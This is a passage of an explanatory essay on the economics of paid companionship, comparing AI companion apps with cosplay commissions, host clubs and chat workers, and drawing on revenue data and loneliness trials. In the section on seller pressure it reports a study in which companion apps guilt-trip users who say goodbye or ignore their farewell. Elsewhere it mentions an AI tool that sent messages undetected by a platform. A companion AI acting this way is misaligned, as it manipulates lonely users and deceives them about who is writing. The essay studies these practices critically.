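But few people could afford to hire a human to do what Gu's chatbot does. Three hours a day at 90 yuan an hour would cost 8,100 yuan a month. Gu can talk to the chatbot, Charlie, almost without limit for little money, yet she still pays much more per hour for a few hours with a student who plays him, so she probably isn't hiring the student for more conversation.

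### Why most app users pay nothing

The best figures on companion app revenue come from MiniMax, which had to disclose them when it applied to list in Hong Kong. They combine Xingye with Talkie, its version for other countries. In the first nine months of 2025, the two apps averaged about 20 million monthly users and brought in US$18.75 million, or 94 cents per monthly user over the nine months. Gu's 720 yuan would match the revenue from more than 100 such users.

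Advertisers supplied 60% of that revenue. The rest came from 1.39 million paying users, who spent an average of US$5.44 (about 38 yuan) each over the nine months. More than 51 million devices opened one of the apps for the first time in that period, so fewer than 3% of the devices that used the apps can have belonged to someone who paid.

Mohammad cites a much higher estimate of 40 to 50 yuan a month for the average user of Chinese companion apps, which presumably covers only users who pay. Both figures could be right if a typical payer subscribes for about a month and then stops. MiniMax's average was US$7 in the same months of 2024, when it had about a third as many paying users, so the newer customers seem to have spent less.

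Other apps' earnings are even more uneven. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* cites data from the research firm Appfigures that put revenue per download at US$1.18 in 2025, up from US$0.52 in 2024. The top 10% of apps earned 89% of the revenue, so a typical app earned far less than the average.

There seems to be no public figure for a companion app's revenue per user in 2026. TechNode reports that MiniMax's consumer products earned US$42.6 million in the first half of the year, about twice as much as a year earlier. But that total includes the video generator Hailuo, which in 2025 earned nearly as much as Xingye and Talkie combined.

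Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of users why they don't pay, but the products suggest several reasons. Many people try an app and soon stop using it. By September 2025, Xingye and Talkie had reached 147 million devices or accounts, about seven times the number active in an average month. Those who stay can get a lot for free, and a user who runs out of free messages can switch to another app or, like Chi, ask a general chatbot to play the character.

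Companies can also earn money from users who never subscribe. 虎嗅网 reports that in August 2026, the shopping site Tmall had four male leads from AI-made dramas promote products in specially written romantic episodes. A company that earns a commission on what a character recommends has good reason to let people talk to that character for free.

A scripted character can earn far more than a responsive one. By the lower of two estimates, *Love and Deepspace* earned nearly US$400 million in 2024, about 20 times the US$19.5 million that the chatbot apps Xingye and Talkie earned that year. Its characters can't chat with players about their day, as the chatbots can. The comparison exaggerates what the characters themselves are worth, because the game sells random draws of limited cards, which are very good at getting people to spend. Still, only the game's studio can sell new official scenes with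 characters such as Xavier, whereas general chatbots now offer attention almost for free.

### Competing explanations of demand

Loneliness explains host clubs and chat services better than it explains cosplay commissions. Tanaka went to her first host club because she was lonely after work, and the shy student who hired a virtual girlfriend almost never talked to girls. A lonely person wants company soon, but a commission can take weeks to arrange and is over in a day. Some commission clients also have friends to go out with. Loneliness may lead a woman to the game or chatbot, but it doesn't explain why she would wait for a cosplayer who can play one particular man.

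Fear of men explains why most performers are women, but not why clients pay them, since a woman can avoid men without paying anyone. Customers of host clubs and rental boyfriends pay to meet men, in places where staff or agency rules offer some protection. In AFP's *'Cos commissioning'* (2024), Tian Qian of Fudan University argues instead that the performer's gender is unimportant because the client needs "a vehicle for their emotions". That may be true of what a client feels during a good date, but it can't be true of how she chooses a performer if she would refuse to book a man.

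The wish to control a partner fits AI companions best. Gu edits Charlie's replies, and the article on 虎嗅网 argues that users pay for the certainty that he will answer and that the relationship will resume where it stopped. A commission client gets some of this through the questionnaire and script. But many of Wang and Sun's interviewees preferred cosplayers who added something of their own, and host club customers often give up control as the relationship goes on. Even companion apps now make characters seem to lead lives of their own, which suggests that users want more than obedience.

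Many people who prefer an AI may mainly want to avoid judgement. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked nearly 1,900 people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. Those who chose the chatbot expected the stranger to be slightly more supportive but much more judgemental. People then assigned to talk to a stranger found them considerably less judgemental than they had expected. So part of the demand for AI company may come from people overestimating how harshly others will judge them.

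Love of a particular character best explains why people buy commissions. It explains why clients search for so long, why performers study the story, and why clients prefer a day with Xavier to a day with any pleasant person. Yan also starts from players' attachment to idealised male characters. This attachment explains much less of the demand for Japanese rental partners, who do little to play a character on a date, or for virtual lovers, whose clients often ordered a type such as the "uncle next door".

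Some buyers also enjoy performing. He Ming both performs and books other cosplayers. Yuki, the housewife who pretended to adore her host, had more fun when she acted too. This enjoyment would explain why clients pay for proposals, photographs and scenes at a graduation, which add little if all they want is comfort. It doesn't explain why Cheng Yu messaged her AI boyfriend at one in the morning after closing her restaurant, when she had no audience and presumably little energy for performing.

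### A third date with the same cosplayer

Clients may care about the performer as well as the character, as one case in AFP's article suggests. Feng Xinyu, 19, loves Jesse, a musician in the otome game *Light and Night*, and says she isn't interested in "3D men", meaning real ones. She had twice hired Xu Yunting to play him, for about US$70, before she spent US$2,800 on a trip of several days with another cosplayer who played Jesse. She then went back to Xu for a third date, saying, "We really click."

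Feng's return to Xu shows that the two performers were not interchangeable, though they dressed as the same character. It also shows that paying more doesn't always buy a better experience. But it doesn't establish that Feng had become attached to Xu. She explained her preference by saying that Xu was "just like the character from the game". A theatregoer may likewise return to one actor's Hamlet because it is the best Hamlet, without feeling attached to the actor.

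A better test would be to let Feng choose between Xu playing a different character and a stranger playing Jesse. If she chose Xu, at least some of her attachment would have moved from the persona to the performer. Her remark that it felt as if they were "meant to be together" is ambiguous, since "they" could be Feng and Jesse or Feng and Xu.

Other clients give clearer evidence that attachment can shift from the character to the performer. Lin An could no longer separate the character from the woman playing him, and Rynee Ren kept checking her cosplayer's social media pages. Neither reaction makes much sense if the performer is only a means of portraying the character. But the client whose dates began to feel like outings with a friend lost interest in paying for them, so familiarity with the performer doesn't always increase demand.

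When a buyer's attachment shifts from the character to the performer, the performer gains an advantage that a studio or app can't easily copy, because it comes from the time they have spent together. Another cosplayer could learn Jesse's story but would have no memories of earlier dates with Feng.

### The same words from a person and from an AI

If buyers pay extra for a human, they should value a kind message less when they think an AI wrote it. Rubin and colleagues tested this in nine studies with 6,282 participants (*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, 2025). In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some that another participant was writing it and others that an AI was, but an AI wrote all the replies.

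People who thought a human had replied found the message more empathetic than those who did not, with an effect size of 0.34. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought a human had replied would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with 272 participants and a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47.

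The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which are central to what a companion sells. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected the supposed human had used AI. Hosts and chat partners who let software draft their affectionate messages risk a similar reaction if buyers suspect it.

Rubin and colleagues also measured how much time, rather than money, people would give up for a human reply. Participants were willing to wait days or weeks, even though a chatbot would have answered immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. Waiting is harder for someone who is miserable late at night than for a volunteer in a study.

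When people compare real human messages with real AI messages, however, the AI often does better. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside readers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders, and even when they knew who had written each one. These readers were judging comfort meant for someone else, so they may have cared less who offered it.

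In the four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI replies they received higher. The AI's lead was large when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies (0.83 points for empathy on a seven-point scale in one study). It shrank to 0.18 against especially good human replies, some of them from crisis responders. Competition from a chatbot's writing may therefore threaten skilled performers much less than average ones.

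These preferences are modest and vary a great deal between people. In the study that used participants' own experiences, 48% chose a human most of the time, 26% chose an AI most of the time, and the rest split their choices evenly. The human premium seems to be positive for many people and negative for a sizeable minority, which an average would not show. A cosplayer needs only a few clients who strongly prefer a human.

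Shi and colleagues found the reverse preference, with 63% to 76% of participants across their studies choosing an AI over a human stranger. These participants were choosing a partner for a live conversation, while Wenger's were choosing a single message. Fear of judgement probably matters more when the other person can reply. In five-minute text conversations, participants who asked for an AI and got one rated it well above a human partner. Those who wanted a human but got an AI found it no more empathetic or enjoyable than a human, although they were somewhat more satisfied with it. Another AI model rated the replies to both groups as equally empathetic, so the difference seems to have come from the participants' attitudes.

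None of these experiments asked participants to spend money, and no published study appears to have measured how much people would pay for human rather than AI company. The participants also talked by text with strangers about subjects set by the experimenter, whereas someone hiring Xu as Jesse wants to spend time with a character she already loves and hold hands. The results are more relevant to paid chat partners, who text with customers they haven't met. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute concludes from the work of Rubin and colleagues that human emotional skill may become more valuable as AI improves. But what people can charge for it also depends on how many others offer it, which higher ratings in an experiment don't show.

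The premium may also shrink as people get used to AI. Shi and colleagues assigned people to a five-minute conversation with either an AI or a human. Afterwards, 70% of the AI group said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of the human group. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Gu still hires a student to play Charlie, although her daily conversations with the chatbot are about as personal as such conversations can be.

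## Whether buyers gain, and who is exploited

Jade Gu keeps hiring a student to play Charlie, so by the usual economic measure, consumer surplus, each commission leaves her better off. But Chi Cheng's case suggested that this measure is a poor guide to how much a buyer gains if the seller can strengthen her wish to buy.

### When the seller creates the attachment

Suppose a woman tries a companion app that costs 20 yuan a month. She would pay up to 30 yuan for the chats, so her consumer surplus is 10 yuan. Over the next six months, the app's character learns her history, messages her when she stays away and tells her he misses her. She enjoys the chats no more than she did at first, but losing him would now upset her so much that she would pay 200 yuan a month to keep him. The company then raises the price to 68 yuan.

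| Yuan per month | First month | Seventh month |
|---|---|---|
| Value of enjoying the chats | 30 | 30 |
| Value of not losing him | 0 | 170 |
| Most she would pay | 30 | 200 |
| Price | 20 | 68 |
| Measured consumer surplus | 10 | 132 |
| Enjoyment minus price | 10 | −38 |

The buyer's measured surplus has risen to 132 yuan, but she is 38 yuan a month worse off than if she had never opened the app. Cancelling would still hurt her more than paying does, at least until the distress faded. Consumer surplus correctly predicts that she will keep her subscription, but it doesn't show whether she was right to start it.

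The example assumes that attachment grows while enjoyment stays the same, which may underrate the app. People would also pay a great deal to avoid losing a friend, but attachment to a friend usually grows because the friendship does both people good. To find out whether the same is true of a paid companion, researchers have to measure how buyers' lives are going as well as what they would pay.

*Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes the design of a trial of AI conversations in France. The researchers planned to ask participants how many euros they would want for giving up generative AI for a week, and noted that this sum might rise even if wellbeing did not.

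### Trials of AI company

A single conversation with an AI companion can make people less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) had online workers spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot and by 7.1 among the 46 who talked to a person. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference between chatbot and human, and the human partner was another paid participant with no particular reason to be kind.

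In a longer experiment, 314 people completed seven daily sessions with a companion that remembered their earlier chats. Loneliness dropped by about six points during an average session. But people who only filled in a daily questionnaire also became less lonely over the week, and the chat group did not improve any faster from day to day, so there was little sign that the relief from each conversation accumulated.

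De Freitas and colleagues also tested what made the chatbot comforting. A caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 for an unemotional assistant built on the same model. Feeling heard accounted for most of the difference. The Hangzhou student wanted the same thing from her cosplayer, so the chatbot competes with the cosplayer to provide an important part of what she paid for.

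Over a month, the results are less encouraging. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to very "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, expressed emotion and confided in the user.

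People at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also finished with a stronger wish for future AI company, by about 6 points. Warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional health or to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection.

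Kirk and colleagues call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking". About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, as in the example of the 68-yuan app. The researchers estimate that a warm chatbot produces one more such case per 23 users than a cold one, or one more per 11 if the users also discuss emotional subjects. But 45% came to both like and want the chatbot more, so growing attachment was not usually a sign of this problem.

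The moderately warm version produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate version. A company that tunes its chatbot to please people in short tests may therefore end up near the level of warmth that makes them most attached.

The British trial mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another, and so did the 28-day ChatGPT trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 participants use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and varied what they discussed and whether they typed or spoke. An early version of the paper reported small benefits from voice, but the revised version found no significant effect of any of these conditions. People who used ChatGPT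 for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how long to use it, so the chatbot may not have caused the difference.

The French trial had a comparison group that carried on as usual. Half of its 12,365 participants were instructed to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that this made them lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate more dinners alone. But they rated the conversations as pleasant, according to Fortune's account of the trial, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Enjoying a conversation can therefore be as misleading a sign of benefit as being willing to pay for it.

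The harm may have been slight. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), so a statistically significant effect could be too small for most people to notice. The participants also had to find something personal to discuss every day. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might prolong brooding and leave someone less inclined to call a friend. People who chat with a game character about everyday things, such as lunch, may have less to brood about.

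*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away. The study recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to stop for US$40 a week. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. A randomly chosen person from that group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group only about 53% of the time. Mood and general wellbeing did not change.

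Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The trial therefore provides little evidence about AI boyfriends, but it suggests that a chatbot can replace some human contact even if its users don't love it.

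Not every trial with a comparison group found harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Studies of people who chose a companion for themselves cover longer periods but can't establish causation. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Those who kept up an intense relationship with chatbots spent less time with people and had lower wellbeing. Loneliness may be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026)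 describes a different year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people turned to chatbots for company, and those who did so were lonelier later.

Overall, AI company seems to relieve loneliness for an evening but not improve the following month, and it may make that month slightly worse. The trials could still underestimate what willing users gain, because most of them told participants to chat, and Shi and colleagues found that people responded better to an AI when they had chosen it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also suggests that well-designed companions might help people approach human relationships with more skill. Nobody appears to have run a trial among Chinese otome players, who begin with a character they already love.

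### Company from human strangers

Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, ran a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, as 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports, and Sam worked no better than the journal.

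The students benefited from their chat partners, but they were not buying a service, so the result may not apply to paid chat partners. Each partner was also new to the university and may have wanted a friend, and the two could meet on campus. Part of the benefit may have come from being useful to someone else. Many buyers of companionship pay to avoid that obligation, so they may lose some of the benefit.

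A trial of telephone calls comes closer to one-sided attention from someone doing a job. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 240 older American adults served by a meal delivery charity during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sixteen callers briefly trained in empathetic conversation phoned half of them over four weeks, daily for the first five days and then as often as each person wished.

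The review *Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness among minority ethnic populations* reports that average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls, and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not. The effect was 0.48 standard deviations, nearly five times the effect of giving up ChatGPT for two weeks. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received calls would be less lonely about 63% of the time. The callers did not have to become real friends to help. But the participants were unusually isolated and 69 years old on average. The comparison group also received no calls, so an AI caller might have helped too.

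What the caller does seems to matter too. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a trial with 1,151 lonely older adults who lived alone in poverty. They received friendly calls, calls that taught mindfulness, or calls that used behavioural activation, which encourages people to plan rewarding activities. Three months after the calls ended, mindfulness and behavioural activation had both reduced loneliness more than friendly conversation had. A commission might similarly have a lasting effect if it led a client to do more with the rest of her week. The depressed client Beimin saw eight times may be an example, but cosplayers are not trained to encourage this.

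No trial of cosplay commissions or rental partners seems to exist. The telephone trials are only loosely relevant, because the calls were free and the callers were not playing a role. Some clients describe the parting at the end of a commission as withdrawal, so a questionnaire the next day could give a very different result from one a month later.

Researchers could run such a trial fairly easily, because clients already book weeks ahead. They could offer a discount to clients who agree to be randomly assigned a date in either two weeks or three months. Before the later dates, they would compare the two groups' loneliness, spending and time with friends. By the standard sample-size formula, about 140 clients would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the American phone calls. An effect as small as that of giving up ChatGPT would require about 3,100.

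### How sellers put pressure on buyers

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of a weakness, such as loneliness, attachment or a lack of other work. This can happen even when both sides gain from the exchange, and a buyer can end up no happier without having been exploited. In this market, sellers can exploit buyers, and companies can exploit their performers.

| | Main risk to the buyer | Main risk to the worker | Does the seller earn more as the buyer spends more? |
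|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Pressure to stay, affection that depends on payment, loss of the character | No performer | Yes, but subscription prices set a limit in many apps |
| Paid chat partner, openly playing a role | Attachment | Low pay, exhaustion | Yes, through longer bookings |
| Hidden chat worker | False belief about who is writing | Pay per message, secrecy, no right to refuse | Yes |
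| Cosplay commission | Attachment, costly exclusive deals | Expenses, long days, harassment | Only through more dates or extras |
| Rental partner | Attachment | Clients who break the rules | Yes, by the hour |
| Host club | Debt, false promises, threats | Sales rankings, fines, customers' unpaid bills | Yes, with almost no limit |

Debt is the most damaging of these pressures, mainly at host clubs that offer credit tabs. A customer who no longer believes that her host loves her still owes the money. An app that charges by the month can waste a user's money, but she can stop paying as soon as she sees through it. A cosplayer who takes half the fee in advance is later owed only the balance and the day's costs.

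A threat to withdraw affection can work on a customer who owes nothing. A host who says he can't see a customer again unless she spends more is making such a threat, which Japanese law now forbids. An app can put a user in a similar position without anyone intending to threaten her. The company behind Jiaqi's companion may simply have limited its memory to paying members, but she had to renew her membership to restore its memory of her.

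Charging for affection is not always unfair. A rental boyfriend who charges for another hour is giving up another hour of his time. The case is different when a company makes a character colder and then charges the user to make him warm again, as Da Pao described, because the user is paying to relieve a disappointment the company created. But this can be hard to tell apart from an ordinary limit on a free service, since a character with fewer features may seem less loving.

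Other apps put pressure on users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), another study by De Freitas and colleagues, tested six platforms, including Character.AI and Talkie, the overseas version of Xingye. An OpenAI model played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges with a companion. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each platform and identified six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that the user was hurting the companion by leaving, while others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

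Because software played the user, these conversations can show what companions write but not how a lonely person would feel on reading it. A friend might also ask one last question before parting, but a friend eventually wants to sleep, and a cosplayer has to go home at the end of the day even if her character is reluctant to leave. An app has no such need to stop, although long conversations do cost its owner money. A company that earns most of its revenue from advertising, as Xingye and Talkie do, has more reason to prolong a chat than one that sells unlimited conversation for a flat fee.

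A cold farewell can also hurt. At the end of the British trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Companies could therefore let a character say goodbye kindly without letting him try to talk the user out of leaving.

Buyers also lose different things to host clubs and AI companions. A woman in trouble at a host club can owe millions of yen, whereas the average paying user of Xingye and Talkie spends a few dollars. Few app users will face financial ruin. They are more likely to lose time, which spending figures don't measure, including some they would have spent with other people.

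### How companies and customers exploit workers

Low pay is common in these trades, but it does not by itself show exploitation. A cosplayer at the bottom of the price range keeps slightly less per hour than Michael Geoffrey Asia could earn by sending a message a minute from fake profiles in Nairobi. But she chooses her characters, can turn down a client, and may have taken up the work because she enjoys it. He needed the money for his family and could not refuse a conversation.

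Hobbyists can still be exploited. A client who books a full day and allows no time for food is taking advantage of the performer's goodwill. Performers who accept very low fees also make it harder for others to earn a living from commissions, though they may not see themselves as part of an industry.

Harassment depends partly on whether performer and client meet. A cosplayer or rental girlfriend risks unwanted touch, and some clients later watch a performer's social media obsessively. Chat workers are physically safer but may have to spend whole shifts in sexual conversations. An agency can protect its workers with clear limits, as Rent-Kano does by forbidding hugs and kisses, if it sides with the worker when a client breaks them. Independent cosplayers have to enforce their own limits.

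Secrecy makes other kinds of mistreatment harder to stop. Asia could not tell his wife why the work upset him. Workers who cannot discuss their jobs struggle to compare pay or complain together. Customers who believe they are writing to Jessica in California can't object to the workers' conditions. Cosplayers at least know who their clients are and can warn one another about bad ones.

When a worker's pay depends on a customer's spending, exploiting one can lead to exploiting the other. A host like Hide, whose club fined hosts who had no customer on a Sunday, has a strong reason to call a woman who can't afford to come. He is still responsible if he lies to her or threatens her, but the club has set up his pay so that he loses money by being honest.

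A fee agreed in advance removes much of this pressure. The student who plays Charlie earns the same 720 yuan whether Gu falls in love or is only mildly amused. The student may still want another booking, and a very attached client like Lin An can be worth a lot to a performer. But during the day they spend together, the performer gains nothing by making the client miserable or jealous.

Replacing workers with AI would solve only part of the problem. If a chatbot took over Asia's profiles, nobody would have to spend the night pretending to be Jessica. But Asia would lose his wages, and the customers would still believe they were talking to a real woman.

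### Is all paid intimacy exploitative?

Some critics would say that paying for affection is exploitative in itself, so better terms would not fix it. They would argue that a lonely buyer is in a poor position to bargain, and that the performer has to sell signs of love that people normally give freely. They would object most to the seller profiting from the buyer's loneliness, because a seller who relieved it would lose a customer.

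That last point is serious, but it applies to many respectable trades. Physiotherapists, for example, lose patients who recover. People still trust them because professional rules, reputation and conscience usually keep them from prolonging an injury. Profiting from a need becomes exploitation when the seller deepens the need or uses it to impose terms that the buyer would otherwise refuse. An afternoon with a rental girlfriend, at a known price and with a fixed end, need not involve either.

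The terms of the work also matter a lot to workers. Beimin and Asia both accepted money to express affection they did not necessarily feel. Beimin enjoys taking care of people and meets her clients openly, while Asia became withdrawn at home and felt guilty at church. If payment were the main wrong, their experiences should have been more alike.

The critics may also be comparing paid intimacy with an idealised version of unpaid intimacy. Hee-seung Irene Lee noted that many young women find unpaid intimacy unequal too. Neither a woman who pays a cosplayer for one considerate day nor the cosplayer is obviously treated worse than a woman who looks after an inconsiderate boyfriend for nothing.

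The criticism is stronger when buyer and worker have very unequal choices. Many cosplayers and their clients are students with similar lives, and some people, like He Ming, are both. Asia, however, had to keep writing or risk losing his job, while his customers could close the chat and go to bed. Payment allowed a company to profit from an inequality that already existed.

### Does consent settle the matter?

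There is a strong case for the opposite view, that adults may buy and sell company on whatever terms they accept. Yuki knew that her host was acting, played a part herself and had a good time. Neither she nor Gu has asked anyone to intervene, and a small average rise in loneliness among French adults would be a poor reason to forbid Yuki's evenings out or to take Charlie away from Gu.

But people can consent only to what they know about, so Sachiko's host and the company that employed Asia cannot use consent as a defence. Consent between buyer and seller also doesn't cover other people the arrangement affects, such as a child who believes a hired actor is his father.

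Even when the seller is honest, buyers cannot fully predict how company will change them. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected. In the British trial, a month of conversations with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for more AI company, but a single conversation did not. A new user therefore consents before she knows how hard it will be to stop.

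Buyers could deal with some of this by setting spending limits before they become attached. Lin An spent far more than she had planned. If a platform had let her set her original budget as a limit and made her wait a week before raising it, she would have had time to reconsider. She might still have gone ahead, but she would have chosen the limit herself instead of having a regulator decide what a cosplayer is worth.

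Consent is an even weaker defence of how companies treat workers with few alternatives. Accepting the chat job may have been Asia's best choice, but that does not make it fair to forbid him from telling his wife about it or refusing a conversation. His employer could have dropped both rules and still offered him the job.

What a buyer would lose by leaving now is a more useful test of exploitation than whether she consented at the start. A commission client who doesn't book again loses the character's company and perhaps a deposit. A woman with a large tab at a host club can stop visiting, but she still owes the money. The user of a companion app is somewhere between them. She can cancel in a minute, but she may lose two years of conversations unless the company lets her take the character and his memories elsewhere.

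## How AI companions and paid human work may combine

A user who can export her character's memories from an app can give them to another app, or to a person who will play the character. Companies and customers already divide the work of companionship between AI and people in several ways, some much better documented than others.

### Four arrangements

AI can replace the human worker, and some agencies have already used it to replace the chatters who wrote for OnlyFans performers. A man from one agency told Reuters in 2024 that a tool called FlirtFlow could write and send messages without human help and without the site detecting it. The agencies' own accounts are fairly good evidence, though they are more than two years old.

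AI can also handle daily contact while a human supplies occasional presence. Jade Gu, a 26-year-old art theory student in Beijing, keeps up her relationship with Charlie this way, according to *The AI Boyfriend Boom* (Costigan, 2026). Her case shows that the arrangement is possible but provides almost no evidence of how common it is.

In other cases, a human sends messages that AI writes. OnlyFans bans bots, so a company called Botly sold software that wrote the messages and left a person to press "send". OnlyFans's chief executive, Keily Blair, knows that some performers use AI to write to followers, according to Tubefilter's *OnlyFans investor says it will “never use AI in any capacity”*, but nobody has published how common this is. Botly's human sender has the job because of OnlyFans's rule, not because customers prefer a human, and would lose it if the rule changed. The main evidence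 on people speaking an AI's words face to face is still the ten-minute echoborg experiments.

The evidence is weakest for humans who work unseen behind an apparent AI. Asia suspected he had done this but had no proof. Each message he sent carried a code that identified its writer, and he thought customers saw a different screen that hid the handovers between workers. Such a business would also struggle to cover its costs today. At five US cents a message, 1,000 replies a month would cost US$50 in wages, slightly more than the price of the companion app EVE's most expensive plan.

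### How many users would have to hire a performer

AI companions could take work from chat partners and still increase total spending on human company, if enough users went on to hire someone in person. A simple model shows how many that would take:

*Spending on embodiment* = *N* × *h* × *m* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of people attached to AI characters, *h* is the share of them who hire a performer in a given year, *m* is the number of meetings each client books, and *f* is the fee.

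The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a million people are attached to AI characters, 1% of them hire a performer, and each client books three days a year at 700 yuan a day. Performers receive 21 million yuan a year. Suppose also that 70,000 customers who each spent 600 yuan a year on human chat partners have switched to AI. The chat partners lose 42 million yuan a year, twice what the performers gain.

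The break-even share is the lost chat income divided by what performers would earn if every attached user hired one:

*h* = 42 million ÷ (1 million × 3 × 700) = 2%

Above 2%, AI increases total spending on human company and is a complement overall. Below 2%, it is a substitute.

The result is less favourable when measured in hours of work, because an hour of texting costs much less than an hour with a cosplayer. If the chat partners charged 15 yuan an hour, they lost 2.8 million hours of paid work. A cosplayer earns 700 yuan for seven hours, or 100 yuan an hour.

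| Share who hire a performer | Change in spending on human company | Change in hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −21 million yuan | −2.59 million |
| 2% | None | −2.38 million |
| 5% | +63 million yuan | −1.75 million |
| 13.3% | +238 million yuan | None |

Between 2% and 13.3%, customers spend more on human company but buy fewer hours of it. The people who gain would also be different from those who lose. A student who texts clients from a small city may be unable to play Xavier convincingly in Shanghai, or unwilling to meet strangers.

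The share should include only clients who would not have booked without AI. If half of the clients would have hired a cosplayer anyway because they loved the game, the break-even share for spending doubles to 4%. The break-even share would rise further if existing clients booked less often because a chatbot satisfied them.

Nobody has measured the real share, and the removal of AI companions in July 2026 produced no booking data from which to estimate it. Users' spending on apps suggests that even 2% would be hard to reach. Most users pay nothing, and attached users, though keener than average, would each have to spend 2,100 yuan a year to match the clients in the example.

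Better AI could also increase the number of people attached to characters while reducing the share who hire performers. In the model, if the number doubled and the share fell from 1% to 0.4%, spending on performers would drop by a fifth.

### Economists on work that stays human

The model covers one small market, but economists have also asked whether people across a whole economy would still pay for human work if machines could do everything.

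*Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that goes to humans merely because they are human. It argues that such jobs will last only if customers can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine is as good or better, and have enough income to pay. Customers today can easily tell that a cosplayer is human, but they can no longer tell whether a chat partner is, unless they have some other proof of who is writing.

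Meeting all three conditions would not guarantee a decent wage. Korinek and Juelfs point out that if too few nostalgic jobs survive, competition for them could push pay below what a worker needs to live on. Companionship already shows signs of this problem, since hobbyists accept very low fees for commissions and applicants far outnumber the jobs on RentAHuman.

The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful in *What will be scarce?* (2026). He argues that automation will make ordinary goods cheap, leaving people with more money to spend elsewhere. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on what he calls the relational sector, where the human is part of the product. In the United States, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in 2022, but the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education.

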